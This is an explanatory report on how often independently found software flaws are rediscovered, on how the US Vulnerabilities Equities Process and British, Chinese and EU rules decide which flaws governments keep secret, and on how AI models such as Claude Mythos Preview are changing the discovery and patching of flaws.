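A low rediscovery rate has two possible explanations. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people seldom find the same one, in which case patching a single flaw protects users only modestly because attackers have others. Or flaws may be scarce but very hard to find, in which case each patch removes something attackers would struggle to replace. Ablon and Bogart note that experts disagree about this. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful, while the security specialist Dan Geer thought they were scarce enough for the American government to buy every one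 on the market.

### A high estimate, then a lower one

In July 2017 Herr and Schneier (2017), working with a Harvard student, Christopher Morris, reported a much higher rate in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*. They had collected more than 4,300 flaws from makers' records and found that 15% to 20% were discovered independently at least twice within a year. They combined this rate with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held, and suggested that rediscovery of the agency's flaws by others might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

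In October 2017, Herr, Schneier and Morris corrected the numbers in *Taking Stock*. They had relied on the "duplicate" labels in the bug tracker for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, had produced many of those duplicates by itself, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. The team checked the records by hand, kept only duplicates from two different parties, and limited the Chrome data to finished releases. That left 2,679 flaws, of which 340 (12.7%) had been reported more than once. They also dropped the calculation about the NSA, because nobody outside the government knows how the flaws the NSA knows about differ from those everyone else finds.

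The corrected rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites use. In a typical case, an outside researcher reported a Chrome flaw in February 2011 and a Microsoft employee reported the same flaw eleven days later. One flaw had eleven duplicate reports, the most of any.

The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates among 57 flaws. It omits Heartbleed, the best-known rediscovery in the library's history. A Google researcher and a Finnish security company found that flaw within days of each other in 2014, after it had sat in the code for years. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher. Including Heartbleed would raise the rate to about 5%.

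### Why the estimates differ

| Study | What it covered | What counted as rediscovery | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment, 2005 | 182 Microsoft flaws | Two outsiders reported it before the patch | 7.7% |
| Finifter and colleagues, 2013 | Browser bug bounties | More than one finder | 4.6% for Chrome |
| Ablon and Bogart, 2017 | 207 private exploits | An outsider made the flaw public | 5.8% in a year, 0.9% in 90 days |
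| Herr and Schneier, July 2017 | Over 4,300 flaws | Two reports, including some false duplicates | 15–20% in a year |
| Herr and colleagues, October 2017 | 2,679 serious flaws | Reports from two different parties before the patch | 12.7% |

The biggest difference is who was looking. Browser makers get reports from many people who search the same popular code, often with the same tools and for the same rewards. Exploit developers want flaws that will keep working, and they often search by hand. Ablon and Bogart point out that people who read code by hand often find different flaws from people who use fuzzing, which means feeding a program junk input until it crashes. Public researchers' finds should therefore overlap more with each other than with a private group's.

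Herr and colleagues also counted a flaw as rediscovered when an outsider reported one that the maker's own staff or testing system had already found. That makes sense for their study, since an attacker could use similar tools, but it produces a higher rate than Ozment's way of counting would.

In their 2017 studies, Ablon and Bogart could follow a secret flaw for years, while Herr and colleagues could follow one only until its patch came out, after which people stop reporting it. One person connected with OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that open-source projects sometimes release a patch in seven days, which leaves little time for anyone to report the flaw again. They found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. By three months the rediscovery rate had reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with less than 1%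 in Ablon and Bogart's RAND data. Nobody knows how many more people would have found the Chrome and Android flaws if they had stayed unpatched for five years, as the flaw behind EternalBlue did while the NSA kept it secret.

All the studies miss criminals and spies who find a flaw and keep quiet, and some companies record only the first report they receive. Herr and colleagues concluded that their rediscovery rate was probably too low. They also studied only serious flaws, and figures from the bug bounty company Bugcrowd suggest that less serious ones have more duplicates. In its data, 16.9% of flaws in the most serious category had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

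Other errors make independent rediscovery look more common than it is. People occasionally submit the same flaw under several names to collect more than one reward. Finders also watch each other. When the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy spent months publishing flaws in Microsoft's malware scanner, anyone following him could see that it was a promising place to look. If two people then found the same flaw there, their discoveries would not have been entirely independent.

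The RAND data are probably the closer match for a state deciding whether to retain a flaw, since they come from people who do similar work for similar purposes. Herr and colleagues objected that the sample was small and that nobody else could check the data, which remain secret. The Shadow Brokers' leak allows a rough check. Herr and colleagues counted five serious flaws in it, one of which others had already used in attacks, a rate of 20%. They rightly warned against relying on this figure, since a sample of five is compatible with true rates from under 1% to about 70%.

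If 5.76% of secret flaws become public each year, as RAND estimated, about a quarter do so within five years, which is how long the NSA used EternalBlue. On RAND's survival estimate, about half do. The chance that a particular tool leaks over the same period was estimated at 10% to 14%, if each theft takes a tenth of an agency's tools. So an agency may be more likely to lose a flaw to rediscovery than to theft. Rediscovery is usually less harmful, though, because the finder often reports the flaw to the software's maker.

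### When the finders are AI models

These studies all describe people, helped by fairly simple testing tools, before AI models could find serious flaws by themselves. Their rates can't be substituted for the chance that two AI models find the same flaw, which has to be measured separately. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and the types of flaws people find, so the old rates are probably out of date for human finders too.

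The older studies give reasons to expect a rise. Ozment listed similar tools first among the reasons for rediscovery. He also mentioned that when somebody discovers a new type of flaw, many people look for other examples of it. Ablon and Bogart warned that people using the same techniques could often find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. A widely available AI model is a shared tool, and it can look for many more kinds of flaw than a fuzzer can. Different companies' models may also behave alike, because their developers train them on much of the same public code and published descriptions of old flaws.

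In June 2004, members of a cryptography mailing list debated whether experts tend to find the same flaws. Simon (2004) argued that experts in a field tend to think alike, and asked why they should be any different when looking for bugs. Rescorla asked in reply why, if two auditors would find the same bugs, obvious errors survive for years in popular code. One plausible answer is that no competent person had read that part of the code, because there are few experts and a lot of software. That explanation gets weaker as it becomes cheap to run a capable model over an entire program.

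Rescorla's formula for *p* supports the same conclusion. He argued that the chance of rediscovery can't exceed the share of a program's flaws that people ever find, and in 2004 he thought that share was small. If AI models enable people to find most of a program's flaws, that limit rises towards 100%, and his main reason for not disclosing flaws no longer applies.

More finders also raise the chance of rediscovery. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of finding a particular flaw this year. With a hundred independent finders, the chance that at least one finds it is about 10%, and with a thousand it is 63%. But a thousand people using the same model are not independent. If the model is good at spotting that flaw, many of them will find it; otherwise, perhaps none will. An agency that found a flaw with a model its rivals can also use should therefore assume a higher chance of rediscovery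 than the average rate.

Defenders who rely on similar models could also underestimate how many flaws are left. Suppose a program has 300 flaws and two models find 30 each. If they search at random, they will have about three in common. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They multiply the sizes of two catches and divide by the number of fish that appear in both. Here that method gives 300, the correct total. But if similar training leads both models to search the same places and they have 15 flaws in common, the method gives only 60. The models would have found 45 different flaws between them, and the defenders would believe this was three quarters of the total when it was 15%.

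There are also reasons to expect the rediscovery rate to fall. Makers can use the same models, and once they have patched everything a model can find, only the flaws it misses remain. Such a flaw might go unnoticed by others for some time, until a better model comes out and many people find it at once. Ablon and Bogart's constant risk would describe this pattern poorly, and the five-year estimates based on it would be too high for some years and much too low for others.

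Counts of duplicates in bug bounties could easily give a wrong rediscovery rate. If one company runs a model on the same program fifty times, counting its repeated finds as rediscoveries would repeat the mistake that Herr and colleagues made with ClusterFuzz. If two companies run the same model and both report the same flaw, the duplicate should count, because an attacker could have found the flaw the same way. A useful study would record who ran which model on which version of the code, including unsuccessful searches.

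Rediscovery is even harder to measure for mathematical weaknesses, since there are far fewer of them. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in encryption that is in use, which suggests that one company's lead in this kind of work may be short. But outsiders cannot tell whether the companies found the same weakness, and this is a single case that became public because both reported it.

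## How do governments decide which flaws to keep?

An agency that finds a flaw has to guess how likely it is to leak and how soon someone else will find it, then weigh that risk against what it could learn by keeping the flaw secret. On paper, US agencies share this decision through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which sends the question to a board of officials from several departments. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision, such as the NSA's interest in keeping a flaw open or the interest of departments that protect banks and power stations in closing it.

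### How the process became public

The privacy group EPIC traces the process to a working group that started in 2008 and aimed both to make the government better at attacking its adversaries and to protect public and government systems at home. The working group recommended a procedure for cases where these aims conflict, and the resulting policy took effect in February 2010. The policy put the secretariat, which receives the flaws and keeps the records, in the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, the part of the agency that defended American systems.

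The process hardly ran for its first few years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, says in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing flaws between 2010 and 2013, and that its reviews did not reach the National Security Council (NSC), the president's security staff. The NSA was using EternalBlue by 2012, so it first chose to keep it while the process was barely operating. Outsiders don't know whether the board ever reviewed it.

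In December 2013 the President's Review Group, a panel Obama appointed after the Snowden leaks, recommended a stricter rule. The government should normally get zero-days patched quickly. In rare cases it could use one for a short time to collect high-priority intelligence, but only after senior officials from all the departments concerned had reviewed the plan. According to Healey's *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Obama made disclosure the default in January 2014, so an agency that wanted to keep a flaw had to argue for it.

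The public learned of the government's process for deciding which flaws to disclose because of Heartbleed, the flaw in OpenSSL that exposed much of the web in April 2014. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it to collect intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American spy agencies, denied the report and said the government would have disclosed so serious a flaw. To support the denial, it revealed that the process existed and called it "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities", but did not mention that most agencies had ignored it for three years.

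Later that month Daniel published nine questions on the White House blog that he wanted agencies to answer before they kept a flaw secret. He asked how widely the product was used, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, and whether the government would notice if someone else were exploiting it. He also asked how badly the agencies needed the intelligence, whether they could get it another way, and whether they could use the flaw briefly and then report it. Daniel added that there were no hard and fast rules, so officials could agree on all nine answers and still disagree about whether to keep the flaw.

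The written policy stayed secret until the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the group that had built the DES-cracking machine, sued for it. The government released a heavily redacted copy in September 2015 and a fuller one the following January. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, pointed out that the government had blacked out the list of participating departments in the first copy, although that paragraph was marked unclassified.

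In November 2017 the Trump administration published a revised charter. The Washington Times linked the release to anger about the stolen tools behind that year's attacks. Charlet and colleagues called it a reversal of the government's earlier secrecy, and New America's OTI, which had campaigned for reform, welcomed it in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017). The 2010 policy had emphasised the government's own interests. Under the new charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), agencies should put the public's interest in security first unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

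### One flaw, start to finish

Suppose an NSA analyst finds a flaw in a router used by thousands of American companies and a foreign army. The flaw qualifies for the process if an agency discovered it after February 2010 and neither the maker nor the public knows about it. The NSA sends the secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation, in this case to keep the flaw.

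The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to claim a stake and say whether they agree. If one objects, experts from both sides and the secretariat have seven business days to look for a compromise. If they fail, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly.

The board has ten members: the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Department of Defense and the FBI through the Department of Justice. The board tries to reach a consensus and votes if it can't. An outvoted agency has five business days to contest the result, and the case then goes up through the NSC and, in principle, to the president.

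The charter's criteria fall into four groups. For the router, the defensive questions include how many Americans depend on it, what an intruder would need in order to use the flaw, and how likely others are to find it. The operational questions are what the flaw would yield against the foreign army and whether the agencies have another way in. The last two groups cover what would happen to the government's relations with industry and with allies if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

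One of the defensive questions members have to consider, which Rescorla asked in 2004, is whether attackers would study the patch to attack people who had not installed it, and whether enough users would install it to outweigh that harm. The charter has no formula for the answer, and Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that a reliable one exists. She told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggled to gauge the risk from many flaws, because other companies had built its code into medical devices, banking machines and other products that it could not count. The board has to make the same estimate about another company's product without asking that company.

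If the board decides to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to tell the router's maker. If every stage takes the full time allowed, the maker could find out about two months after the analyst's discovery. If the board keeps the flaw, it reviews the decision every year until it decides to disclose it, the flaw becomes public or someone fixes it. If the government learns that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw, members have one business day to reconsider.

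The board also has options between these two. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how agencies may use the flaw, or tell the maker by "indirect means", which the policy does not explain. In the router example, the board might let the NSA use the flaw against the foreign army for three months and then require that it be reported to the maker.

The charter made the White House cybersecurity coordinator, then Rob Joyce, the director of the process. Joyce had earlier run the NSA's hacking unit. In May 2018, six months after the charter came out, the administration abolished his post. An equivalent official can take over the role, but most of the process is only policy. Zero Day notes that Congress has put only the reporting requirement into law, and a president can change the rest as long as the congressional intelligence committees are informed.

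### Flaws the board never sees

An agency does not have to submit a flaw for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or got it from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. It must still report such flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many there are.

The exemption for purchases covers the very flaws that are riskiest to keep. A seller needs a buyer to keep a flaw secret only if it plans to sell the same flaw to others, so the American agency is probably not the only holder. In the RAND study, the few exploits that the private group had bought lasted a much shorter time than the rest. A flaw whose seller has other customers can hardly count as "nobody but us", yet the board doesn't get to vote on it.

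The best-known case began in December 2015, when a married couple shot and killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock an iPhone that one of them had used. In March 2016 the FBI dropped the court case because an outside company had sold it a way into the phone, for what the FBI's director implied was more than a million dollars. A month later the FBI said it had bought the use of the tool but not the rights to its technical details, so it had nothing to submit to the board.

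Healey thought the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw. The FBI said it could not have told Apple much, because it did not know how the tool worked. This is a gap in the process, because an agency that buys the use of a tool without learning how it works never acquires a flaw in the charter's sense, so there is nothing to review.

The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the Australian company Azimuth Security sold the tool, which relied on a flaw in code from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Mozilla fixed the code in a routine update a month or two after the FBI got into the phone, and the tool stopped working. Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, the L3Harris division whose general manager sold exploit components to a Russian broker.

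Cryptography also gets separate treatment. The Register's *The four problems with the US government's latest rulebook* (2017) objected that anyone who finds a flaw in equipment or a cryptographic function that the NSA has certified or approved reports it to the NSA, which takes charge of it and submits it to the board. This is practical because the NSA protects the government's classified systems and would have to repair them. But the NSA also advises on the ciphers that everyone else uses, so it would learn of a mathematical weakness in one of those ciphers before the departments that might want to warn the public.

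### What the numbers leave out

In October 2015 the NSA announced that it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. Makers had fixed some of the rest before the NSA told them, and the agency had kept the others for national security reasons. Reuters reported, citing current and former officials, that the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them. The 91% figure could therefore be accurate and still include many flaws that the agency had exploited for years.

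The government kept repeating the 90% figure without the counts behind it. In 2019 Congress required an annual report with an unclassified appendix for the public. Senator Wyden released the first appendix to appear, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, in January 2025. In fiscal 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, of which 29 were first submitted that year and 10 were flaws the board had kept in earlier years. The law also requires the report to give the number that makers later patched, but the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

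The law covers the years back to 2018, but as of early 2025 the office had published only this one, and it does not seem to have published one for any later year.

The page gives no total for flaws reviewed or kept, so nobody can calculate a percentage from it. But the 2023 counts, 29 new flaws disclosed at first review and ten old ones released after being kept, allow a rough check on the 90% claim. If the 29 were 90% of the new flaws, the board kept only about three that year. At that rate, it would have needed more than three years to build up the ten old flaws, even if it released every flaw it had ever kept. If instead flaws enter the stock about as fast as they leave it, the board would be keeping at least ten new flaws a year and disclosing at most 29 out of 39, or 74%, at first review.

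Both figures can be true if "more than 90%" means the share that the government eventually discloses. The board may also have been clearing a backlog in 2023, and one year is limited evidence. If the government did add ten flaws a year to its stock and kept each for three to seven years, it would hold 30 to 70 at any time. That fits Healey's 2016 estimate that the NSA held dozens, although it leaves out whatever the exemptions cover.

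The appendix also leaves out how long the board had kept the ten old flaws and why it let them go. Moussouris observed that at every earlier review, the members must have decided that the risk had not grown enough for the agencies to stop using the flaws. If the board changed its mind because others had started exploiting them, that would be evidence of how often rivals find the same flaws as the NSA. The researchers discussed in the last section had to estimate that rate from browser bugs and a private company's files.

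Even complete counts would give every flaw equal weight. An agency that reported ninety-nine minor bugs and kept EternalBlue would have a disclosure rate of 99%. A better measure would weight each flaw by the number of people it exposed and the years it stayed open. The agencies could calculate this, at least roughly, without naming any products.

### Who pays when the board is wrong

When the NSA keeps a flaw, it gains intelligence that it can show to the president. If the flaw leaks, most of the harm falls on others, such as the English hospitals hit by WannaCry in 2017. If a given tool has about a 10% chance of leaking over five years, as guessed earlier, and a leak does $4 billion in damage, the lower estimate for WannaCry, then the expected loss from keeping a tool like EternalBlue is $400 million. Almost none of that would come out of the NSA's budget. Most flaws would do far less damage,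 but it would still fall mostly on outsiders.

Secrecy makes it harder to correct a mistaken decision to keep a flaw. If a rival finds the flaw and uses it quietly, only the people who argued for keeping it are in a position to connect the attack to that decision. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden complained to Zero Day that the public does not know how many of the board's decisions were unanimous, or how often the agencies that use flaws outvoted the ones that defend against them.

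Only about four of the ten members have a large interest in hacking, so in principle the defenders should win such votes. Peter Swire, the law professor who served on the 2013 panel, told The Christian Science Monitor (*How Washington evaluates software vulnerabilities*) that it was important to involve bodies such as the Commerce Department because the decisions have commercial consequences. But the agency that wants to use the flaw also tells the others how useful it is. A Commerce official can estimate how many companies own the router, but has little basis for disputing the NSA's claim that it needs to read the foreign army's messages.

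In a June 2016 paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, Schwartz and Knake, who had both worked on cybersecurity at Obama's NSC, proposed that the president write the process into an executive order, publish the criteria and release annual totals. They also wanted to move the secretariat from the NSA to the Department of Homeland Security, stop agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements with sellers, and let independent watchdogs review decisions. The 2017 charter adopted the proposals for published criteria and an annual report, but it left the secretariat at the NSA and kept the exemptions.

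After WannaCry, members of Congress introduced the PATCH Act, which would have put the Vulnerabilities Equities Process into law with the Secretary of Homeland Security as chair, but it never came to a vote. Willcockson (2021) argued again for a statute in *Revamping the Vulnerabilities Equities Process*. Third Way's *To Patch or Not to Patch* proposed seven steps for the Biden administration to make the process more open and accountable.

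The agencies reply that the public benefits too. *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017) recounts the blog post that accompanied the charter, in which Joyce wrote that the government needs some flaws to pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". He called weighing the risks and benefits a vital responsibility of the federal government. Outsiders can see neither the attacks the NSA prevented nor the flaws that rivals quietly found. Other governments would not give up the flaws they have found even if the United States reported all of its own.

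Joyce's point about the benefits is fair, but he had weakened it the year before. While he was still running the NSA's hacking unit, he told a security conference that state hackers use zero-days less often than people think, because most networks have easier ways in. If so, an agency that reported a flaw would usually still have another way in. Joyce's argument is strongest for the hardest targets, which keep their systems up to date and don't fall for fake emails.

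The NSA does sometimes report valuable flaws. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital signatures and, for the first time, took public credit for a disclosure. An attacker could have used the flaw to pass off malicious software as genuine, as Flame's makers had done by other means. OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports the praise for the agency's turn towards defence but questions how deep it went. A single case cannot settle that question, but it does show that the agency can gain a reputation for protecting people by disclosing flaws.

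Moving the secretariat to another department would probably change less than reformers hope, since it only handles the paperwork and the NSA would still know more about each flaw than the other participants. The NSA's own structure may matter more. The 2013 panel recommended moving the Information Assurance Directorate out of the agency, but in 2016 the NSA merged it with the spying side and did not set up a separate cybersecurity directorate again until 2019.

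The agencies would find it harder to argue with an audit of old decisions. Every time an agency submits a flaw, someone has to judge how likely others are to find it. The board has been collecting those judgments since 2014 at the latest, and by now it must know how many of the flaws others found. An inspector with the right clearance could compare the predictions with the outcomes and publish a single number. If the agencies had predicted that one flaw in fifty would be rediscovered and the true figure was one in five, the board would have reason to discount their next prediction.

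### Britain, China and the European Union

Charlet and colleagues had urged other governments to match the seriousness of the American charter. Britain published its own process a year later, in November 2018. GCHQ runs it and by default tells the maker about a flaw. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies first reviews each flaw. If they want to keep it secret, the case goes to a board and, where necessary, to a committee under the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The agency reviews each retained flaw at least once a year.

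Britain is more open than the United States about who is in charge. GCHQ finds the flaws, uses them and decides what to do with them, but an official whose job is defence has the senior say in disputes. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who checks how the agencies use their surveillance powers, oversees the process. The only American equivalent is the congressional committees that receive the classified report. However, GCHQ publishes no annual count, and it involves other departments only when it thinks they are needed.

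Britain also exempts some flaws from review. GCHQ need not review flaws that an allied agency has already considered and shared with it. It also does not review flaws in products that the maker no longer supports, on the reasoning that nobody would write a patch. Windows XP weakens that argument, because Microsoft no longer supported it but still patched it the day after WannaCry struck. People who learn that an old product has a dangerous flaw can also stop using it.

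A 2021 Chinese rule makes companies report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, so the government can learn of flaws without finding them itself. China has published nothing comparable to the American charter on what happens next, but a 2023 Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced part of the reports' route. It found that the ministry shares them with China's national computer emergency response team, whose partners include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian spy agency that Western governments blame for much Chinese hacking.

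Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule probably explained why Chinese state hackers had started using more zero-days. The timing fits, but the hackers were also getting better, and Microsoft could not show that any particular flaw used in an attack had come from the ministry. Flaws could still reach hackers this way, and a flaw is nearly always unpatched two days after the software's maker learns of it.

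The Chinese government wants companies to tell it promptly about the flaws they find, as the case of Alibaba shows. In November 2021 an engineer at the company's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of websites use to keep records. He reported it to the volunteers who maintain the program, as coordinated disclosure calls for. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. In the United States, a researcher who finds a flaw does not have to tell the government.

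European law falls between the two. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, companies that sell digital products in the EU have had to give an early warning within 24 hours since 11 September 2026, but only about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In 2023, dozens of security specialists objected that even this would create a list of unpatched flaws that spies could steal or use. The list is still much shorter than China's because it includes only flaws that attackers already have.

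### A process built for dozens

Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the American process has to change because AI is finding so many new flaws. Daniel helped revive the process at the White House, and Jason Healey estimated the NSA's stock of flaws. They recall that the process grew partly out of the NSA's own worries, since its hackers found some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to report them. They are now concerned about the rules for keeping flaws for offensive use, which date from a time when finding one took a skilled person weeks or months.

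Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that more than 100,000 flaws had been made public in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The board never sees public flaws, so the number that matters for it is how many the government's own agencies and contractors find with the same tools, which is secret.

Suppose agencies submitted a thousand flaws a year for review. The board handles only the flaws that agencies disagree about, so if they disagreed about one in ten, it would face about eight a month, which it could probably manage. But each department would have to study four new flaws every working day and reply within a week. A department with a small security staff might stop reading them, and would then miss one it should have contested.

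The simplest way to reduce that load would be to let an agency report a flaw it doesn't want to keep directly to the product's maker, and tell the other agencies afterwards. Only the flaws that an agency wanted to keep would need the full procedure. This would match the presumption in favour of disclosure that has been official policy since 2014. However, another agency might be using the same flaw in an operation and would want to know before it was reported. A one-day check for conflicts would deal with most such cases.

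How AI tools change the odds of rediscovery matters more than the number of flaws. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that a researcher has already used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, to find new flaws in real software. Its makers cannot monitor what people do with a downloaded copy. So a "nobody but us" claim is hard to defend for a flaw that such a model can find. A flaw that took a year of human work to find, or required a model that no rival has, may still be safe to keep secret for a while.

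When flaws are abundant, the agency loses less by giving one up, but reporting it also protects people less because attackers have others. The balance depends on whether makers can patch flaws faster than attackers can find them, and Hendrix and Faler describe outages that followed hurried patching, which is not encouraging. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects a return to the early 2000s, when worms that spread through common flaws did more harm than careful spies. When one of them, SQL Slammer, spread in January 2003, the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet for a week. If he is right, the board should give more weight than it did in 2017 to the harm that a common, easily exploited flaw can do, and the case for keeping anything like EternalBlue is weaker than it was then.

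The yearly review also looks too slow, because a new model can enable many people to find a hidden flaw at once. The board could tie its reviews to model releases, which the government already has a way to prepare for. *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026, under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before its public release. Officials could use the model to search the products whose flaws they have kept secret. If it found one of those flaws, they would have up to a month to warn the product's maker before the public could run the same search.

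This test would measure rediscovery rather than leave it to a guess, which none of the studies before 2026 could do for flaws the government holds. It would err on the side of keeping flaws, because a model that missed a flaw in one search might find it in another, or with a better-informed user. The NSA would also have to let the model examine the products whose flaws it most wants to hide, in a setting where neither the company nor anyone else could see the search.

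The order does little to get the flaws to people who can fix them. The newsletter complains that it covers how to benchmark what the models find but not how the findings reach defenders. The administration has since set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which the Treasury helps to manage, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for it were overblown, though it might help organisations decide which patches to install first. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for a coordinated international effort by governments, software makers and the operators of essential services.

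Running a clearinghouse for flaws alongside a board that can keep them secret is awkward, because companies will want to know whether a flaw they give to one part of the government can reach another part that uses it. The charter covers any unpublished flaw the government learns of, unless the maker already knows about it. An AI company that finds a flaw in someone else's product can therefore keep it outside the charter by telling the maker first. That option isn't available for a mathematical weakness, which has no maker to tell. Soghoian, who thinks the equities process favours secrecy, cites a Reuters report from December 2026 that the NSA has proposed a "first look" at the findings of AI companies' cryptography research.

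## How has AI changed the discovery and repair of software flaws?

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to firms that make or run widely used software, including Microsoft, Apple, Google, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their products before anyone else had a comparable tool.

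Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by late May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. It had found fewer than a tenth as many two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. According to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, Reuters later put the programme's total at over 100,000 flaws between April and July, though that figure may include minor ones.

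Some of these counts rest on the model's own judgement, so their accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Anthropic also ran it on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Of the flaws that the model rated high or critical, Anthropic had 1,752 checked, nearly all by outside security firms. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

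### Microsoft's backlog

Microsoft's experience is the best documented, because ProPublica saw a recording of an internal meeting in mid-May and the accompanying slides. In April alone, the model had found 90 "critical" flaws and 141 "important" ones in SharePoint, which companies and governments use to manage documents. A manager said the engineers were in "a mad dash" to catch up. Microsoft expected Anthropic to release the model around 1 June. One engineer asked whether adversaries would have the company's bugs on 2 June, and two colleagues said yes.

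The SharePoint team planned to fix the critical flaws first, then the important ones in August, then about 300 moderate ones, so an important flaw found in April might stay unfixed for four months. An outside researcher who had reported the same flaw would normally have published it by then, but nobody sets a deadline for flaws that a company finds in its own products.

Fixing the worst flaws first is standard practice, but Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that this approach may underestimate the risk. An attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and models like Mythos Preview are good at finding the combinations. Microsoft replied that its risk assessments have long taken this into account. In July the company released patches for more than 600 flaws, three times the record set in June. Only seven were of low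 or moderate severity, and hackers were already exploiting one of those seven.

Microsoft got more time than it expected. According to CPO Magazine, Anthropic did not release the model on 1 June, and the US government then blocked access to it worldwide for part of the month on national security grounds. Anthropic eventually released a more limited model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries and predicted that many competitors would have similar models within six to twelve months, which meant December 2026 at the earliest.

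### Faster attacks

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, tracks the time from a flaw's patch to its first exploitation. Zafran, another security company, cites Mandiant's finding that the average fell from 63 days to less than zero in seven years, meaning that attacks typically begin before there is a patch. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch, which would have been about normal at the start of that period.

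AI cannot explain most of that fall, because much of it happened before models could write exploits. The average also covers only flaws that somebody attacked, and attackers ignore most flaws. But Google Cloud reports that attackers already use AI models to help write exploits, and Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in September 2026 that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

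Google's Project Zero now plans for the worst case, in which attackers exploit a flaw the same day its patch is released. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, calls this a reasonable though imperfect model because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly. If the model holds, users are exposed from the day a patch is released until they install it. In 2017, English hospitals failed to install one critical patch within 59 days, and in July 2026 Microsoft released more than 600 patches in a single day.

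The flaws that AI finds may also be more dangerous than average. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports from the same September analysis that they are more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer from a distance. Part of the reason may be selection, since people who search with AI tend to look for the worst flaws and report those first, as Anthropic does.

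### The queue as a stockpile

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the first figures to a security mailing list in May, so readers can see how the queue has grown.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
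| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates the projects received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the queue, even if Anthropic stopped reporting today. The estimate is rough because some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and some reports are false alarms, since Anthropic sends many without an outside check. Anthropic also removed duplicates before publishing the November total.

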